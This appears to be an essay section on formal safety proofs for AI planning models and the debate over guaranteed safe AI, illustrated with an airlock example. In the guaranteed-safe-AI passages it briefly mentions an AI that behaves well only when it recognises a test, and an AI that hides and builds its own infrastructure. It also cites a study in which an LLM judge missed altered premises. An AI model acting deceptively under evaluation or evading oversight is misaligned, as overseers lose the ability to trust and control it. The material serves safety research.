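Tests like these are poorly suited to forbidden conditions because they reject tasks without a plan. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that incomplete initial facts can make a task unsolvable and that running a planner reliably exposes such failures. That works when the task should have a plan, but when the goal is a forbidden condition, the user hopes the task is unsolvable, so the same error looks like the desired result. A repair loop that requires a plan would instead reject a correct model of a safe airlock and keep changing it until both doors could be open at once.

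Experience with robots suggests which premises fail most often. *UniDomain* (2025) describes a system that learns planning domains from demonstrations. Of its planning failures, 53.4% came from misidentified or misplaced objects, which gave a wrong initial state and would violate the start condition of a safety proof. Another 33.3% came from missing actions or predicates, which would violate the step condition, and 13.3% came from a misread goal, which would violate the harm condition. Critical actions were also missing from 39% of the domains that failed during learning, though the system's refinement loop corrected all of these before use.

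### Measuring which way a model is wrong

For a safety proof, a model that forbids too much is worse than one that permits too much. Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, use a measure that separates the two errors. They take a sample P of plans for a task in the true domain and a sample P′ of plans for the same task in the generated domain. The score is

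½ × (share of P that is valid in the generated domain + share of P′ that is valid in the true domain).

A low first share means the generated domain blocks things that can really happen, and a low second share means it allows things that can't.

Suppose the airlock's handle really works at any time, but a generated domain requires in-closed before anyone can pull it. The inner door starts open and the goal is out-open. Let P contain the plans "pull-handle" and "close-inner, open-outer". Only the latter is valid in the generated domain, so the first share is ½. Every plan in the generated domain also works in reality, so the second share is 1 and the score is 0.75. A domain that is too permissive could get a similar score, yet its proofs of unsolvability would still hold for the real airlock. Anyone relying on such proofs should therefore look at the first share separately.

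Oswald and colleagues improved generated domains by telling the language model which known plans failed in its domain, or which facts every plan must make true at some point. With this feedback and a search over possible feedback messages, GPT-5 mini generated each domain they tried correctly at least once. This doesn't show that the method works reliably, and it needs plans or facts from a true domain.

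Other methods repair an existing model. A user supplies positive plans, which should work, and negative plans, which should fail, and a program changes the model until they do. The positive plans matter more for safety proofs, because each real sequence of events that the model can't reproduce shows that the step condition fails. For example, a record of someone opening the inner door and then pulling the handle would have revealed the missing action. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (2026) describes several such repair methods and FAMA, a program that instead learns a model of the actions from partly observed runs.

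Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, tested language models on repairing PDDL domains. The best model scored 0.87 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and unnecessary corrections, while the symbolic baseline scored 0.49. But the best model's repairs passed only 82% of the tests on average, and 6% in a domain called Thoughtful. Including the test runs in the prompt raised the best average to 92%. A user can at least rerun the tests and reject any repair that fails one.

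Asking a language model to review the domain is a weaker safeguard. In a preliminary experiment for *Text2World* (2025), a model judged whether generated domains contained errors of meaning and was right 55% of the time, which is close to guessing. Current models are probably better reviewers, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* points out that a new domain has no independent correct version to compare it with, and a better reviewer doesn't solve that problem. The only other source of evidence is the real system.

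### Where verified systems still fail

Distributed systems, in which several servers keep copies of the same data, give some idea of what goes wrong after a proof succeeds. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems with machine-checked proofs, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs:

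| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi assumed that one read from the network returns a whole request |
| Verification tools | 3 | incompatible libraries let incorrect programs pass |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's did not guarantee that a duplicated request is carried out only once |
| Verified protocols | 0 | none |

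In several of these bugs, as with the emergency handle, the real system changed in a way that the model left out. Chapar's servers sent updates in a way that allowed the network to lose or duplicate packets, but its algorithms were designed for a reliable network. When the network delivered an old update twice, a server applied it again and could overwrite newer data.

The proofs worked well for the parts they covered. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for protocol bugs, which are common in mature unverified systems. The faulty connecting parts had only a few hundred lines each, so the researchers built a testing toolkit that concentrates on them and detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the result suggests that tests of a system that relies on a planning certificate should focus on the code that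 turns sensor signals into facts and "open-inner" into a motor command.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose basing AI safety on proofs about a model of the world, an approach they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three components: a world model that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that provides a proof or a bound on the risk. In planning, the domain model serves as the world model, the forbidden condition as the safety specification, and the certificate with its checker as the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues also require the world model to cover all relevant future effects and, where feasible, to overestimate what can happen.

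They mainly argue that tests are not enough. Testers can miss a serious fault, an AI system that recognises a test might behave well only during the test, and conditions change after deployment. They compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later helped reduce the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

The obvious objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies:

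- A world model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.
- An AI system can only be a serious danger if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible.
- Every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.

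The formula in the first reply shows that long guarantees require a very accurate model. If a model is wrong at most once in 10,000 steps, a proof covers 1,000 steps with a probability of about 90%, but 10,000 steps with a probability of only about 37%. Someone also has to justify the error rate, ε. The reply about dangerous AI systems seems weaker. A system carrying out a plan has to predict only one path and can correct its course on the way, while a safety proof has to cover every path, including those nobody has thought of. The point about assumptions is right, but it doesn't show that the assumptions will be true.

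Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that strong guarantees about the physical world cannot be achieved in the near term. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that its landing software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

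Biology is harder still. In Dickson's view, proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body, which has some 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Data on the body's starting state is also missing. Mapping a millionth of a human brain took years and filled 1.4 petabytes. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same objection about biology. The speaker supports verified software but does not accept it as a substitute for other AI safety work.

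One reader answered that Dickson had made the goal harder than necessary. Some of the proposals are narrower, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't produce listed pathogens, and proving that doesn't require simulating a human body. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, added that engineers can design systems so that proofs are possible, rather than having to verify arbitrary ones. The bolt on the airlock's handle is a small example, because it changes the hardware to make the simple model true.

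Another commenter accepted this for properties of the software itself, such as never running two motors in opposite directions, but not for its effects elsewhere. A program might send a harmless-looking series of requests that triggers an unknown bug in a database on another continent. To rule this out, a proof would need a model of every system the program could reach. In reply to a similar question, Omohundro said his aim was to protect infrastructure from attacks by AI systems. He agreed that an AI system that hides and builds its own infrastructure could be a huge problem.

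The disagreement is therefore largely about scope. In an airlock or a network device, engineers can inspect every part and prevent changes that the model leaves out. Nobody can do this for a whole economy. Dalrymple and colleagues say that hand-made models may not be possible for systems that deal directly with human users or sensitive ecosystems. They suggest modelling human behaviour as a set of possible actions instead of predicting it, with a proof that covers every action in the set. The airlock task already works this way, since its certificate holds whichever buttons the crew presses.

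### What has happened since

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs much sooner than with models and data. LeanPlan's machine-written proofs show that the prediction about proofs was right. On models and data, Oswald and colleagues' results are encouraging, but their method still depends on information from a correct domain. Translation into formal language also remains hard to check. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested two language models on 303 logic problems and found that a language model acting as judge missed some altered premises. The paper extends this point to guaranteed safe AI, where a formal system guarantees that the proof is valid but not that the translation is faithful.

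The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the Safeguarded AI programme to put Dalrymple's ideas into practice. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme had dropped its plan to develop specialised AI systems because general ones were improving so quickly. He proposed a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure as a demonstration.

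In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme moved £18 million to tools for modelling and verification, and its first applications are in cybersecurity. This work has a precedent in an earlier American programme, where verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

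Ammann's plan also supports two of Dickson's points. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend mostly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to examine carefully. She also writes that someone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe it concerns the system in question. Dickson had argued that establishing this would take continuous physical inspections.

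Recent research agendas take a middle position. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction but describes them as challenging to construct. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends verification for limits such as which files a process can read. According to the paper, AI coding agents should make verification less expensive, but it cannot remove every risk. Limits of this kind give engineers the best chance of making the step condition true.

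### What the proof still provides

A certificate replaces a search through infinitely many action sequences with a short list of assumptions. For the airlock, the proof that no plan opens both doors uses only these:

- Each door can open only while the other is closed.
- A door that opens no longer counts as closed, and a door that closes no longer counts as open.
- Nothing else opens a door or changes whether it counts as closed.
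- At the start, the doors are not both open, and neither counts as both open and closed.

The proof doesn't use the rule that a door must be closed before it can open, so an inspector doesn't have to confirm it. The inspector can test the interlock by trying to open each door while the other is open. The assumption that nothing else opens a door is the hardest to confirm, because the inspector has to search for handles, maintenance switches and any other way to open one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes how to judge formal proofs within a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe. The paper's criteria include how well the verified model matches the real system and how clearly the assumptions are recorded.

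The modeller can also guard against errors by making the model more permissive. Extra preconditions and delete effects never create new plans, so a modeller who is unsure whether a restriction is real can leave it out, and one who is unsure whether an action is possible can add it. A certificate for the more permissive model also covers the stricter one. However, the permissive model can raise false alarms, because it may allow plans that are impossible in reality. In the extreme case, the delete relaxation ignores all delete effects, so both airlock doors can be open at once and the proof fails.

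When the forbidden condition is reachable, a successful planner returns a plan that leads to it. With the handle in the model, that plan is open-inner, pull-handle. Engineers can try it on an empty airlock. If both doors open, they have found a hazard. If a bolt stops the handle, the model was missing a restriction, which they can add. A planner that runs out of time gives neither a proof nor a plan.

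Both Ammann and Dalrymple et al. recommend that the system compare its observations with the model after deployment. If the outer door's sensor switches to "open" without a command to open the door, no modelled action explains the change, and the controller can stop all further movements. Monitoring can limit the damage from a false premise only if the sensors detect the problem before the harm is done.

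### Why an optimal plan can be harmful

An optimality certificate proves that no plan costs less than the one given, under the model's costs. The proof doesn't cover any harm those costs leave out. In Pereira and colleagues' experiments, for example, every action costs 1, so "optimal" only means that no plan has fewer actions.

In the airlock with the unblocked handle, the inner door starts open, the goal is out-open and every action costs 1. The plan "pull-handle" costs 1, while the safe plan "close-inner, open-outer" costs 2. A validator accepts the harmful plan, and a lower-bound certificate correctly proves that no plan costs less than 1. A planner that accepts any plan might have returned the safe one, but an optimal planner has to return the harmful one. More generally, an optimal planner takes every shortcut that lowers the plan's cost, including those whose harm the modeller forgot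 to count.

Giving a harmful action a high cost prevents its use only when a lower-cost plan exists. The modeller could split pull-handle into two actions, one for when the inner door is closed and one for when it is open, and give the latter a cost of 1,000. The safe plan is then optimal. But if the inner door jams open, the only remaining plan uses the handle at a cost of 1,000, so that harmful plan becomes optimal. To exclude it entirely, the modeller has to remove the action from the planner's choices or certify separately that the goal is safe.

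Errors in the model also affect optimal plans differently from proofs of unsolvability. In the faulty Floortile task, the shortest plan might send a robot across the occupied tile. That plan would end in a collision, but the lower bound would still hold for the real floor, because every real plan also exists in the permissive model.
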